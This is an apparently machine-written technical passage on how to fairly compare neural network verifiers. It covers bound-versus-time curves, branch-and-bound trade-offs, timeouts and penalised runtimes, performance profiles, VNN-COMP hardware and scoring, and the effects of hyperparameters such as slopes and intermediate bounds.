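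Counting calls to a solver has the same weakness. On a network with 200 hidden neurons, Salman and colleagues' LP-ALL solves 400 more linear programs than LP-LAST. The programs for early layers are smaller than those for later ones, so these 400 calls take different amounts of time. A call to a MILP solver can take far longer than any of them.

### Curves of bound against time

A plot of the certified bound against running time shows the result for every time limit. P's curve is 0.5 − 0.2/t and Q's is 1.5 − 3/t, where t is the time in seconds. The curves cross at 2.8 seconds, so P is tighter for shorter limits and Q is tighter for longer ones.

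The crossing point depends on the hardware. If Q ran five times faster, the curves would cross at 0.4 seconds. The values they approach in the long run, 0.5 and 1.5, would stay the same.

We can also fix the bound and measure the time needed to reach it. P needs just over 0.4 seconds to find a proof, and Q needs just over 2. Q needs 6 seconds to reach a bound of 1.0, and P never reaches it. Time to a target bound is a natural measure for a user who only needs a proof, but we have to state the target, and a method that can't reach it has no finite time to include in an average.

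Some methods give a single bound when they finish, so each appears on the plot as a point. The times below are invented, but the bounds come from the two-input network.

| Method | Time | Certified bound on the margin | Another method at least as good on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1 ms | −0.5 | no |
| Linear propagation | 3 ms | 0.5 | no |
| Linear program on triangles | 50 ms | 0.5 | yes, linear propagation |
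| Two-neuron relaxation | 80 ms | 1.5 | no |
| MILP | 200 ms | 1.5 | yes, two-neuron relaxation |

The methods with "no" in the last column form the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on both time and tightness. A user who cares only about these two things can ignore the rest on this instance. On other instances the triangle program or MILP may also be on the front, and a front drawn from averaged results can hide this. De Palma and colleagues also plotted the results problem by problem, with one method on each axis.

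One practical difficulty in drawing such curves is that an unfinished run must still give a valid bound. A dual solver meets this condition, but if a program that searches directly for the relaxation's minimum stops early, its value may be too high to be a certified bound.

The other difficulty is that many solvers use step sizes scheduled in advance. De Palma and colleagues' solvers reduce the step size gradually over the run, so a run scheduled for 1,650 iterations still takes large steps at iteration 600. The bound at that point may be worse than the final bound of a run scheduled for 600. Making a separate run for each time limit is therefore fairer than taking all the bounds from one long run.

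### How two papers compared dual solvers

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD+. The method gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the same neuron values and uses multipliers to penalise differences between the copies. The problem then splits into small parts that a GPU can solve in parallel. Bunel and colleagues reported bounds comparable to those of general-purpose solvers in much less time, and tighter bounds than earlier dual methods in the same time.

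The comparison at equal time is essential because the solvers differ only in how quickly they converge. De Palma and colleagues explain that BDD+, Big-M and an earlier dual method all converge to the same optimum, that of the triangle relaxation, so comparing the relaxations would show a tie.

De Palma and colleagues measured the bounds on a CIFAR-10 network with normal training, at radius 5/255, bounding nine margins for each of the first 2,567 test images. They tuned BDD+ and Big-M to the same average running time, and Big-M gave slightly better bounds on average. Both came close to the triangle optimum in about a tenth of the time the commercial solver Gurobi took to compute it.

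For the tighter relaxation, the baseline was Gurobi with one extra constraint, or cut, per neuron. After 600 iterations, Active Set gave better average bounds in about a twentieth of Gurobi's time, and its bounds were tighter still when it ran two or four times as long. But this baseline isn't the optimum of the tighter relaxation, because adding more cuts would have taken Gurobi too long. The result therefore shows only that Active Set is faster than this way of using Gurobi.

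The hardware also differed, with the dual solvers running on a GPU and Gurobi on four CPU cores, so the factor of 20 reflects both a better algorithm and a different machine. To separate these effects, De Palma and colleagues also ran their solvers on the CPU. Active Set still gave better bounds there than Gurobi in less time on this network, so its advantage doesn't come only from the GPU.

Their other solver for the tighter relaxation, Saddle Point, shows why one time limit isn't enough. With few iterations, Saddle Point was rarely better than Big-M, even though Big-M uses the looser relaxation. Active Set gave tighter average bounds than Saddle Point at small time budgets, but the difference shrank as both ran longer. Starting Saddle Point from a few iterations of Active Set gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

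### Why a looser bound can win inside branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a bound for every piece of the problem, so the total time is the number of pieces multiplied by the average time per piece. A tighter method reduces the number of pieces but usually takes longer on each.

Suppose a fast method takes 1 millisecond per piece, and each split raises the bound by 1. If the bound for the whole problem is −5.5, the program must split six times along every branch before the bound is positive. It computes 2^7 − 1 = 127 bounds, counting the original problem and all intermediate pieces. A tighter method whose bounds are always 3 higher starts from −2.5, splits three times along every branch and computes 2^4 − 1 = 15 bounds.

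| Fast method's first bound | Pieces, fast method | Pieces, tight method | Time, fast method | Time, tight method at 5 ms per piece | Time, tight method at 10 ms per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| −5.5 | 127 | 15 | 127 ms | 75 ms | 150 ms |
| −9.5 | 2,047 | 255 | 2,047 ms | 1,275 ms | 2,550 ms |

On hard problems, the tight method reduces the number of pieces by a factor of about 2^3 = 8, so it is worth using at 5 milliseconds per piece but not at 10. On the two easiest problems, the fast method takes less total time at both speeds, because the tight method can eliminate few pieces or none.

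De Palma and colleagues built this calculation into their verifier. At the start, it measures how much the slower, tighter method raises the bound. It then keeps a running average of how much each split raises the bound, and uses this to estimate the size of the remaining tree for each method. If the slower method would shrink the tree by a larger factor than it raises the time per piece, the verifier switches to it for that part of the tree. The estimate assumes that every branch needs the same number of splits and that the slower method's initial advantage persists. That advantage may shrink, because each split removes some of the relaxation error that the tighter method corrects.

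The test used three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The Base network has 3,172 ReLUs, and Wide and Deep have about twice as many. Each table cell gives the average time, the average number of pieces and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
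| Big-M and Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s; 10,449; 7% | 163 s; 2,402; 3% | 200 s; 2,710; 2% |
| Big-M and Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s; 4,806; 6% | 181 s; 1,404; 3% | 148 s; 1,062; 1% |
| Big-M and Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s; 7,485; 6% | 286 s; 1,635; 3% | 251 s; 1,119; 1% |
| Gurobi, triangle program and one cut | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |

Moderate tightening helped a lot. On Base, adding 100 iterations of Active Set raised the average time per piece by a factor of 3.3 but cut the number of pieces by a factor of 6.6, so the total time halved. Going from 100 to 600 iterations helped on Base and Deep but not on Wide. With 1,650 iterations, the average time was longer than with 600 on all three networks, even though running Active Set longer tightens its bounds.

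The number of pieces also rose between 600 and 1,650 iterations, even though tighter bounds should reduce it. This is probably because Active Set takes longer with more iterations, so the switching rule makes the verifier use Big-M for more of the tree. The number of pieces therefore isn't a reliable measure of tightness when a verifier mixes methods. Timeouts also distort it, because a slow verifier may stop after only a few pieces.

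Gurobi's bounds are tighter than Big-M's, and it used far fewer pieces, but its average time was higher on every network. It also timed out less often on every network, so it decided more of the properties. If each timeout counts as one hour in the averages, the properties that finished on Wide took about 120 seconds on average with Big-M and 580 seconds with Gurobi. Big-M was faster on the easier properties, while Gurobi's tighter bounds were more useful on the harder ones. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores instead of a GPU, so its results don't show how well equally tight bounds would do with a faster solver.

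The same trade-off applies to other parts of a verifier. BaDNB, the verifier presented in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), chooses splits and tightens intermediate bounds with dual algorithms that need little computation, and these made verification significantly faster. The paper describes limiting the computation as a deliberate choice, and suggests that using more of it on selected bounds could help further.

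Later verifiers have mostly combined fast bounds with many splits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools in this annual competition were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on GPUs. Tightness still matters. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, also adds cuts to tighten its bounds. In 2025 its developers introduced a way to tighten intermediate bounds during branch and bound, and reported that it cut total running time by over half on networks used to prove the stability of control systems.

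SuperSimple, a simple tool entered in the next competition, gives some idea of how far fast bounds go without splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and stops if these fail. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Splitting can't explain the whole difference, because alpha-beta-CROWN also used a GPU, cuts and MILP.

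### One query or many?

Latency is the time from the start of one query to its answer. Throughput is the number of queries answered per hour. A verifier can have lower latency than another but also lower throughput, especially when one uses a GPU and the other uses CPU cores.

Suppose a GPU verifier takes 6 seconds per query and handles one query at a time. A CPU verifier takes 192 seconds per query but uses only one core, so a machine with 64 cores can run 64 queries at once. The GPU verifier is 32 times faster on a single query, but on 6,400 queries the GPU verifier takes 10.7 hours and the CPU verifier takes 5.3. If the two machines cost the same per hour, the CPU run costs half as much.

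The result could change again if the GPU verifier processed several queries together, because one small network may leave much of a GPU idle. De Palma and colleagues used more of their GPU by bounding 200 or 300 pieces of the same problem at once. Dividing their total time by the number of pieces measures throughput, and a single piece run alone would take longer than this average. A fair test of throughput should let each verifier group its queries as it needs to, and a test of latency should run them one by one.

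Start-up time matters more when a verifier is started separately for each query than when it runs many queries after one start. Before verification begins, the program may have to start Python or MATLAB, load libraries and prepare the GPU. If this takes 10 seconds and each verification takes 1 second, running 1,000 queries with a separate start for each takes about three hours. If the program starts once and stays open, the same queries take about 17 minutes.

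### Equal-cost machines in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP approximates equal cost by letting each team choose one of several rented Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines of comparable price. Kaulen and colleagues list three choices for 2025:

| Machine | Virtual CPU cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

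Four of the seven tools ran on the g5 machine and three on the m5. Because the two machines have similar rental prices, giving every tool the same time limit roughly equalises the maximum cost per instance. The actual cost still varies, because one tool may finish in a second and another just before the limit. Rental prices also change, so machines that cost the same one year may not the next.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for neural network controllers that instead ran all four participating tools on the same hardware, each packaged with its own software environment. This makes running times easier to compare, and hardware prices don't need to be considered. But one machine may suit some tools better than others, and a tool designed for GPUs loses its advantage on a machine without a good one. VNN-COMP reduces this problem by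 offering a choice of machines, but then part of any difference in running time comes from the hardware.

The VNN-COMP organisers correct for start-up time by running every tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest running time as its overhead. In 2025 this ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. The rules are inconsistent about whether the organisers subtract the overhead from the running time or use it only to adjust the time limits. This made little practical difference in 2025, because speed earned no extra points and tools only had to finish within the time limit.

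The adjustment for overhead is important when time limits are short. The safeNLP benchmark allows 20 seconds per instance. Without the adjustment, NNV's overhead of 14.2 seconds would have left it 5.8 seconds for verification, while nnenum would have had 19.1. With a one-hour limit, 14.2 seconds would be only 0.4 percent of the time. The adjustment covers only the fixed part of the overhead, because measurements on a trivial network don't include the extra time a tool needs to load and prepare a large one.

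The adjusted limits suit a user who starts the verifier once and runs many queries. A user who starts it again for each query has to wait for the overhead too, and should add it back. Since VNN-COMP runs each tool on one instance at a time, it measures latency per instance and doesn't reward a tool that could use spare CPU cores for other instances.

In 2026 the three machine types and the overhead rule stayed the same, but the number of tools grew to 13. Ten used the g5 and, as in 2025, none chose the p3. PyRAT moved from the m5 to the g5, so any improvement in its results since 2025 may be partly due to the new hardware. Overheads ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. CORA's fell from 10.9 seconds in 2025 to 1.0, and SobolBox's rose from 2.7 to 7.4, so a correction measured in one year can't be reused in the next.

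The organisers also published their evaluation platform in 2026, so teams can now run the same tests on their own servers before submitting. The time limits for all 2026 benchmarks total 147.5 hours per tool. Ladner and colleagues explain that running every tool on AWS has become expensive, and say the new platform will make it easier to move the competition off AWS. That move would require another way to equalise cost between CPU and GPU tools. The organisers' ideas for future competitions still include a mode for processing instances in batches, which could measure throughput.

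## How do timeouts and scoring rules change the ranking?

If a verifier reaches a 60-second time limit, we know that it needs more than 60 seconds on that instance, but not whether it needs 61 seconds or a year. Statisticians call this a censored observation. But if an incomplete verifier answers "unknown" after 3 seconds, a longer limit would not change the answer. A comparison should count that instance as unsolved at every limit, not as a run that took 3 seconds.

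Timeouts also make certified accuracy uncertain. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers, each of which alpha-beta-CROWN checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it proved 66.04 percent of the images robust for one convolutional network and timed out on 6.58 percent, so the exact share of robust images is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent. For a wider version of the network, it proved 60.28 percent robust and timed out on 14.33 percent, so the exact share is between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust.

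### Penalised average runtime

Suppose two tools run on the same 100 instances. Tool A solves 60 of them in 1 second each and never solves the others. Tool B solves 80, including A's 60, in 30 seconds each. If we rank the tools by the number of instances solved, A leads when the timeout is at least 1 second but less than 30, and B leads when it is 30 seconds or longer.

Penalised average runtime combines speed and failures in one number by charging each timeout a fixed multiple of the limit. If the multiple is two and the limit is T seconds, with T at least 30, the averages are

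A: (60 · 1 + 40 · 2T) / 100 = 0.6 + 0.8T

B: (80 · 30 + 20 · 2T) / 100 = 24 + 0.4T.

B has the lower average only if the time limit T is above 58.5 seconds. At limits between 30 and 58.5 seconds, B solves 20 more instances than A but has the higher average.

| Time limit | Solved by A and B | Average if a timeout costs the limit | Twice the limit | Ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 60 and 0 | A 8.6, B 20 | A 16.6, B 40 | A 80.6, B 200 |
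| 40 s | 60 and 80 | A 16.6, B 32 | A 32.6, B 40 | A 160.6, B 104 |
| 60 s | 60 and 80 | A 24.6, B 36 | A 48.6, B 48 | A 240.6, B 144 |
| 120 s | 60 and 80 | A 48.6, B 48 | A 96.6, B 72 | A 480.6, B 264 |

Counting each unfinished run as taking exactly the time limit gives a lower bound on the true average runtime, since every such run needs at least that long. Using a larger multiple of the limit penalizes unsolved instances according to how much a user minds them, but doesn't estimate the missing time any better. A paper should therefore state the multiple and check whether the ranking depends on it.

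In practice, the ranking can depend on how timeouts are counted. In De Palma and colleagues' branch-and-bound test on the Base network, Big-M had a lower average time than Gurobi but timed out on 19 properties instead of 15. If the averages count each timeout as the one-hour limit, counting it as two hours instead gives 1,511 seconds for Big-M and 1,489 for Gurobi, which reverses the order. On the Wide network, Big-M stays ahead at two hours per timeout (966 seconds to 978) but falls behind at ten hours (4,422 to 2,706).

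Some comparisons avoid the penalty by averaging over solved instances only. A then averages 1 second and B averages 30 seconds at every time limit of 30 seconds or more. Averaging this way rewards a tool for failing on hard instances. Suppose a new version of A solves 20 more instances in 50 seconds each. The average rises from 1 second to 13.25 seconds, although the new version is just as fast on the instances the old version solved. Averaging only over the instances that both versions solve would produce a tie, but it would leave out the 20 instances that make the new version better.

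### Solved instances against time

Plotting solved instances against time shows how many instances a tool solves within a given time. A's curve jumps to 60 at 1 second, and B's jumps to 80 at 30 seconds. The VNN-COMP reports include these plots, called cactus plots, for each benchmark. Users can read off the count for any shorter time limit and see whether the ranking would change.

For example, VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds per instance on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On each of the first 45 instances, PyRAT took between 1 and 3 seconds, and SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, took between 64 and 70. If both tools had run the same way under a 60-second limit, all 45 of SobolBox's results would have become timeouts and PyRAT's would not have changed. They might have run differently, though, because VNN-COMP passes the limit to each tool, and a tool can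 plan its run around it.

Performance profiles replace absolute times with ratios. Dolan and Moré (2002) proposed them in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. For each instance, we divide a tool's time by the fastest tool's time. The profile gives, for each factor τ, the share of instances on which this ratio is at most τ. At τ = 1 this is the share on which the tool was fastest, and for large τ it is the share that the tool solved. In the example, A's profile stays at 60 percent, while B's starts at 20 percent and rises to 80 percent at τ = 30.

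*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of profiles. Dolan and Moré add that a few problems can't dominate the result the way they can dominate an average. But ratios give small differences on easy instances a lot of weight. A tool that takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 is behind by the same factor as one that takes two hours instead of one.

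A profile can use any positive measure for which larger values are worse, not just time. For example, it could use the verification gap and show how often each verifier's gap is within a factor τ of the smallest. Certified bounds themselves are unsuitable because they can be negative. *LIBOPT*, a guide to software for testing solvers, points out that the choice of measure doesn't affect the right-hand end of a profile, which shows the share of problems solved.

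### When a third tool changes the order of two others

Gould and Scott showed in 2016 that performance profiles can mislead when they compare more than two solvers. Each ratio depends on the fastest tool in the comparison, so adding or removing a tool can change the order of the rest. Suppose three tools need the following times on five instances.

| Instances | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 s | 20 s | 10 s |
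| 4 and 5 | 100 s | 10 s | 20 s |

With all three tools, X is fastest on 60 percent of the instances, Y on 40 percent and Z on none, so Y's profile starts above Z's. If we remove X, Z is fastest on 60 percent and Y on 40 percent, so Z's profile starts above Y's, although neither tool has changed. We can avoid this reversal by drawing a separate profile for each pair of tools. It also doesn't occur in plots against absolute time, because each curve uses only one tool's times.

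*Careful Ranking of Multiple Solvers with Timeouts and Ties* (Van Gelder, 2011) also compares tools in pairs. On each instance, the faster tool wins, but if both time out or their times are almost equal, the instance is a tie. The tool with more wins ranks higher, so Z ranks above Y whether or not X takes part. The method needs no penalty for timeouts, and it allows a simple test of whether the difference in wins could be due to chance. If the two tools were equally good, each instance that isn't a tie would be like a coin toss, and the difference in wins over n such instances would have a standard deviation of √n.

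With a 60-second limit, A beats B on 60 instances, loses on 20 and ties on 20. Its lead of 40 wins is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of √80 expected if either method were equally likely to win each untied instance. Yet B solves more instances and has a slightly better average time when each timeout is counted as twice the limit. Van Gelder's method gives A's 60 faster results more weight than the 20 instances that only B can solve, so its ranking is unsuitable for a user who needs those 20. Pairwise results can also form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

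### How VNN-COMP scores its tools

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, −150 for each incorrect result, and 0 for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". A tool's score on each benchmark is its total points as a percentage of the highest total any tool reached there, and its overall score is the sum of these percentages. One incorrect result cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected points only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

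Earlier editions also gave a bonus for speed. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 edition gave no speed bonus. The 2025 and 2026 editions didn't either. On the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum finished in 0.99 seconds and NNV in 98.3 seconds, and both earned 10 points. In the example with A and B, a 20-second limit gives A a benchmark score of 100 and B 0, while a 60-second limit gives A 75 and B 100.

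The people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, but these normally can't total more than six hours across all instances. A benchmark can have six instances with one hour each or 100 with 3.6 minutes each. The limits on safeNLP (20 seconds for each of 1,080 instances) and ACAS Xu (116 seconds for each of 186) both use up the six hours, so they reflect the number of instances at least as much as the time a user would be willing to wait.

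### Why NNV outscored nnenum in 2025

In the main track of the 2025 competition, nnenum solved 1,596 instances and scored 740.3, while NNV solved 1,101 but scored higher, at 796.4. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the strict check of counterexamples, which allowed no numerical tolerance. The table splits them by benchmark.

| Benchmarks | nnenum: solved | nnenum: score | NNV: solved | NNV: score |
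|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 976 | 90.4 | 348 | 32.2 |
| Ten others that both entered | 620 | 649.9 | 505 | 563.6 |
| Four that only NNV entered | – | – | 248 | 200.6 |
| Total | 1,596 | 740.3 | 1,101 | 796.4 |

Over 60 percent of the instances nnenum solved were in safeNLP. Its lead of 628 instances there was worth only 58 points, because each benchmark contributes at most 100 points however many instances it has. One solved instance was worth 0.09 points on safeNLP and 8.3 points on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 control problems.

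On the 11 benchmarks that both tools entered, nnenum led by about 145 points. NNV took the overall lead with 201 points from four additional benchmarks. Half of those points came from the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, where NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances. When the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance, 19 of these results counted as incorrect and nnenum moved ahead.

Dividing by the best tool's total also makes each tool's score depend on how the others did, much as a performance profile does. On CIFAR-100, NNV's 190 claims set the 100-point mark, so alpha-beta-CROWN scored 67.9 with 129 solved instances, whereas it would have scored 100 without NNV.

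The organisers normalise the scores so that every benchmark counts equally. Without this step, safeNLP would have had too much weight in 2026, when it supplied almost a third of all instances in the main track. But a tool gets nothing for a benchmark it doesn't enter, so its total also depends on how many kinds of network it supports. Averaging each tool's score over only the benchmarks it entered removes that effect, and gives 67 for nnenum and 53 for NNV. However, a tool could then raise its average by entering only easy benchmarks.

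### The 2026 ranking

The scoring rules were the same in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
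| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

Bright solved more instances than NNV but finished two places lower because it entered fewer benchmarks. NNV entered all 11 of Bright's benchmarks and eight others. On the shared 11, Bright tied with NNV on one and beat it on ten, scoring 1,000.5 points in total, compared with about 811 for NNV. NNV earned another 339 points on the other eight. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a user whose network is of a type that Bright supports.

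Penalties for incorrect results kept NeuralSAT behind PyRAT. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but gave 86 incorrect results, leaving it with −3,270 points. The organisers counted this as zero, as they do any negative benchmark total. If incorrect results had scored zero instead of −150 each, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and overtaken PyRAT by about one point. The rule also means that further mistakes on a benchmark don't lower a tool's score once its total there is below zero.

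### Proofs and counterexamples

A tool can find a counterexample without computing any certified bound. VNN-COMP scores, counts of solved instances and the usual cactus plots combine counterexamples with proofs, so they don't measure bound tightness. Penalised runtimes have the same problem unless they cover only properties that hold.

The effect can be large. On safeNLP, the two best tools each found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples but only 161 proofs (39 percent as many), and it still scored 76.2. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved anything. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100 there for 36 counterexamples, and Vibecheck scored 61.1 for 22. This 38.9-point difference is more than half of alpha-beta-CROWN's overall lead of 65.4 points.

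The extended track covered benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track. Its scores depended even more on counterexamples. On three of its six benchmarks, the tools found only counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the track with the maximum 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

Ranking the main track by proofs alone would move NeuralSAT up to third place, ahead of PyRAT, and n2v down from eighth to tenth. The number of proofs is closer to a measure of tightness, but it still depends on which benchmarks a tool enters and how large they are. It also depends on how much a tool can split a problem before the time limit, and SuperSimple doesn't split at all.

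## How do hyperparameters change which verifier looks tightest?

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before a verifier runs, such as the slope of a line or the number of optimisation steps. In the two-input network, changing the lower slope of both ReLUs from 1 to 0 raises the certified lower limit on y from −2 to 0, even though both runs use linear propagation. The upper limit stays at 3, so a test that only used properties such as "y is below 3.5" would not show this effect.

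A modern verifier has many such settings. Alberti's *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* provides a file for running alpha-beta-CROWN on the ACAS Xu networks. With this file, the verifier bounds 1,000 subproblems at a time, runs 10 optimisation steps each for alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN (the part that handles splits), and skips the usual attempt to prove the property before splitting. Changing any of these settings could produce different results from the same tool.

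### The slope of one line

A slightly deeper network shows more of these effects. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use an example with x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. We can write it as

p = ReLU(2x1 + x2), q = ReLU(4x2 − 3x1), v = 4p − 2q,

f = 2p + q − 2·ReLU(v).

The exact minimum of the output f is −33, and interval propagation gives −56. To apply linear propagation, we first need a range for v. Interval propagation gives [−36, 28], so the upper line for ReLU(v) is 0.4375(v + 36), and

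f ≥ 2p + q − 0.875(4p − 2q) − 31.5 = −1.5p + 2.75q − 31.5.

Since p has a negative coefficient, the verifier replaces it with its upper line, which is fixed. It replaces q with its lower line, whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1. Slope 0 gives f ≥ −42, which is tighter than the interval bound, while slope 1 gives f ≥ −66, which is looser. CROWN's adaptive rule would choose slope 1, because the input range of q, [−10, 18], is longer on the positive side. So the choice of this slope determines whether linear or interval propagation looks tighter on this network.

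### Optimisation steps and step size

The best slope for q is about 0.08, which gives f ≥ −40.7. Alpha-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent. Each step changes the slope by the step size times the rate at which the bound improves. Here the bound rises by 16.5 per unit of slope up to the best value and falls by 27.5 per unit beyond it.

With a step size of 0.001, a run that starts at slope 0 reaches 0.0825 after five steps, and the bound is −40.8. With a step size of 0.01, the first step overshoots to 0.165, where the bound is −43.0. The second step would make the slope negative, so the program resets it to 0. The run then alternates between these two slopes and never improves on −42, the bound at slope 0. A comparison that used this step size would wrongly suggest that optimising the slope doesn't help.

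Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound it has found. After one step of the smaller size, that bound is −41.7. Stopping early makes the bound looser, so reports should give the number of steps next to the running time, especially since De Palma and colleagues found that too many iterations can slow down branch and bound.

### Where the intermediate bounds come from

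The range of v is an intermediate bound, and a verifier can compute it in several ways. All the methods below give v a lower limit of −36, but their upper limits differ. Each combination of upper limit and slope gives a lower bound on f.

| How the verifier bounds v | Upper limit on v | Bound on f, slope 0 | Bound on f, best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 28 | −42.0 | −40.7 |
| Linear propagation with its own best slope | 24.5 | −37.8 | −36.8 |
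| Exact | 22 | −34.6 | −33.6 |

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to choose the slope in the final pass. It compares an old verifier, which uses interval bounds for v and slope 0, with a new one that uses linear bounds for v and the best slope. The bound improves from −42.0 to −36.8, but most of this comes from the better range for v, which improves the bound by 4.2 even if the slope stays at 0. With the old interval bounds for v, the new slope would have improved the bound by only 1.3.

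A fair ablation changes one part of a method at a time, so it would use the same intermediate bounds for both slopes. Reporting every combination of slope and intermediate bounds is even better, because the benefit of changing one can depend on the other. In this example, the best slope adds 1.3 to the bound with interval bounds for v but only 0.9 with exact ones. The results should also include running times, since the main reason to inherit interval bounds is to save computation.

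Comparing CROWN with alpha-CROWN can mix the two effects in the same way. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN say that it optimises intermediate and final bounds jointly, in a description included by Ladner and colleagues. Measuring how much the final slopes contribute would require rerunning it with the intermediate bounds fixed at CROWN's values.

Salman and colleagues' linear programs, LP-LAST and LP-ALL, differ only in their intermediate bounds, so comparing them separates the effect of those bounds from that of the final step. On their small convolutional MNIST network, better intermediate bounds increased the mean certified radius about twice as much as solving the final step exactly did, but this ratio is imprecise because the radius search was coarse.

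Marzari and colleagues report a larger effect. They keep the usual linear relaxation but estimate each neuron's range by running the network on random inputs. Their certified radii were up to 3.62 times as large as those from several sound verifiers, including CROWN, alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN. This ratio doesn't measure how much sound intermediate bounds would help, because a sampled range can be narrower than the true one. If sampling found values of v only up to 20, slope 0 would give f ≥ −31.7, which is false because the exact minimum is −33. The method's guarantee is probabilistic, with at least 99 percent confidence, and Marzari and colleagues say they don't intend it to compete with provable methods.

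A verifier may also use the same slope in several calculations, which leaves fewer slopes to store and optimise. In the example, the lower slope for q affects both the upper limit on v and the final bound on f. The best slope for v is about 0.29, compared with about 0.08 for f. Using a separate slope for each gives f ≥ −36.8, but a shared slope gives f ≥ −39.7 at best. Alberti's file enables slope sharing, and a comment next to the setting includes a warning about "slightly looser bounds".

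### Groups, tolerances and splits

A verifier that uses a multi-neuron relaxation has to choose which neurons to constrain together. A network with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 possible pairs, so the verifier usually has to select a few. This choice can change the bound even when the relaxation and the number of pairs stay the same. Suppose we add the outputs of two copies of the two-input network, each with its own inputs. The exact maximum is 4. If the verifier pairs the two neurons within each copy, its upper bound is also 4. If it pairs each neuron with one from the other copy, the bound is 6, the same as for linear propagation, because neurons with no inputs in common don't restrict each other.

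Solver tolerances also affect the bound. A MILP solver usually stops when the gap between its best solution and its certified bound falls within a set tolerance. The smallest margin for "y is below 3.5" is 1.5, so a solver with a 10 percent tolerance may stop at a certified bound of 1.35. A smaller tolerance would give a tighter bound but take more time. Two papers can therefore report different bounds even if they use the same exact encoding.

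In branch and bound, the branching rule determines which input or neuron to split next. The table shows three possible first splits of the two-input network, with linear propagation bounding y on each piece.

| First split | Upper bounds on the two pieces | Pieces left for "y is below 2.8" | Pieces left for "y is below 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | 2.67 and 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 at 0 | 2.67 and 2.67 | 0 | 2 |
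| Sign of z1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting on x1 works best here. Splitting on x2 leaves twice as many pieces for the harder property, and splitting on the sign of z1 fails to prove even the easier property. Anyone comparing two bounding methods inside branch and bound should therefore use the same branching rule for both, or test each method with each rule.

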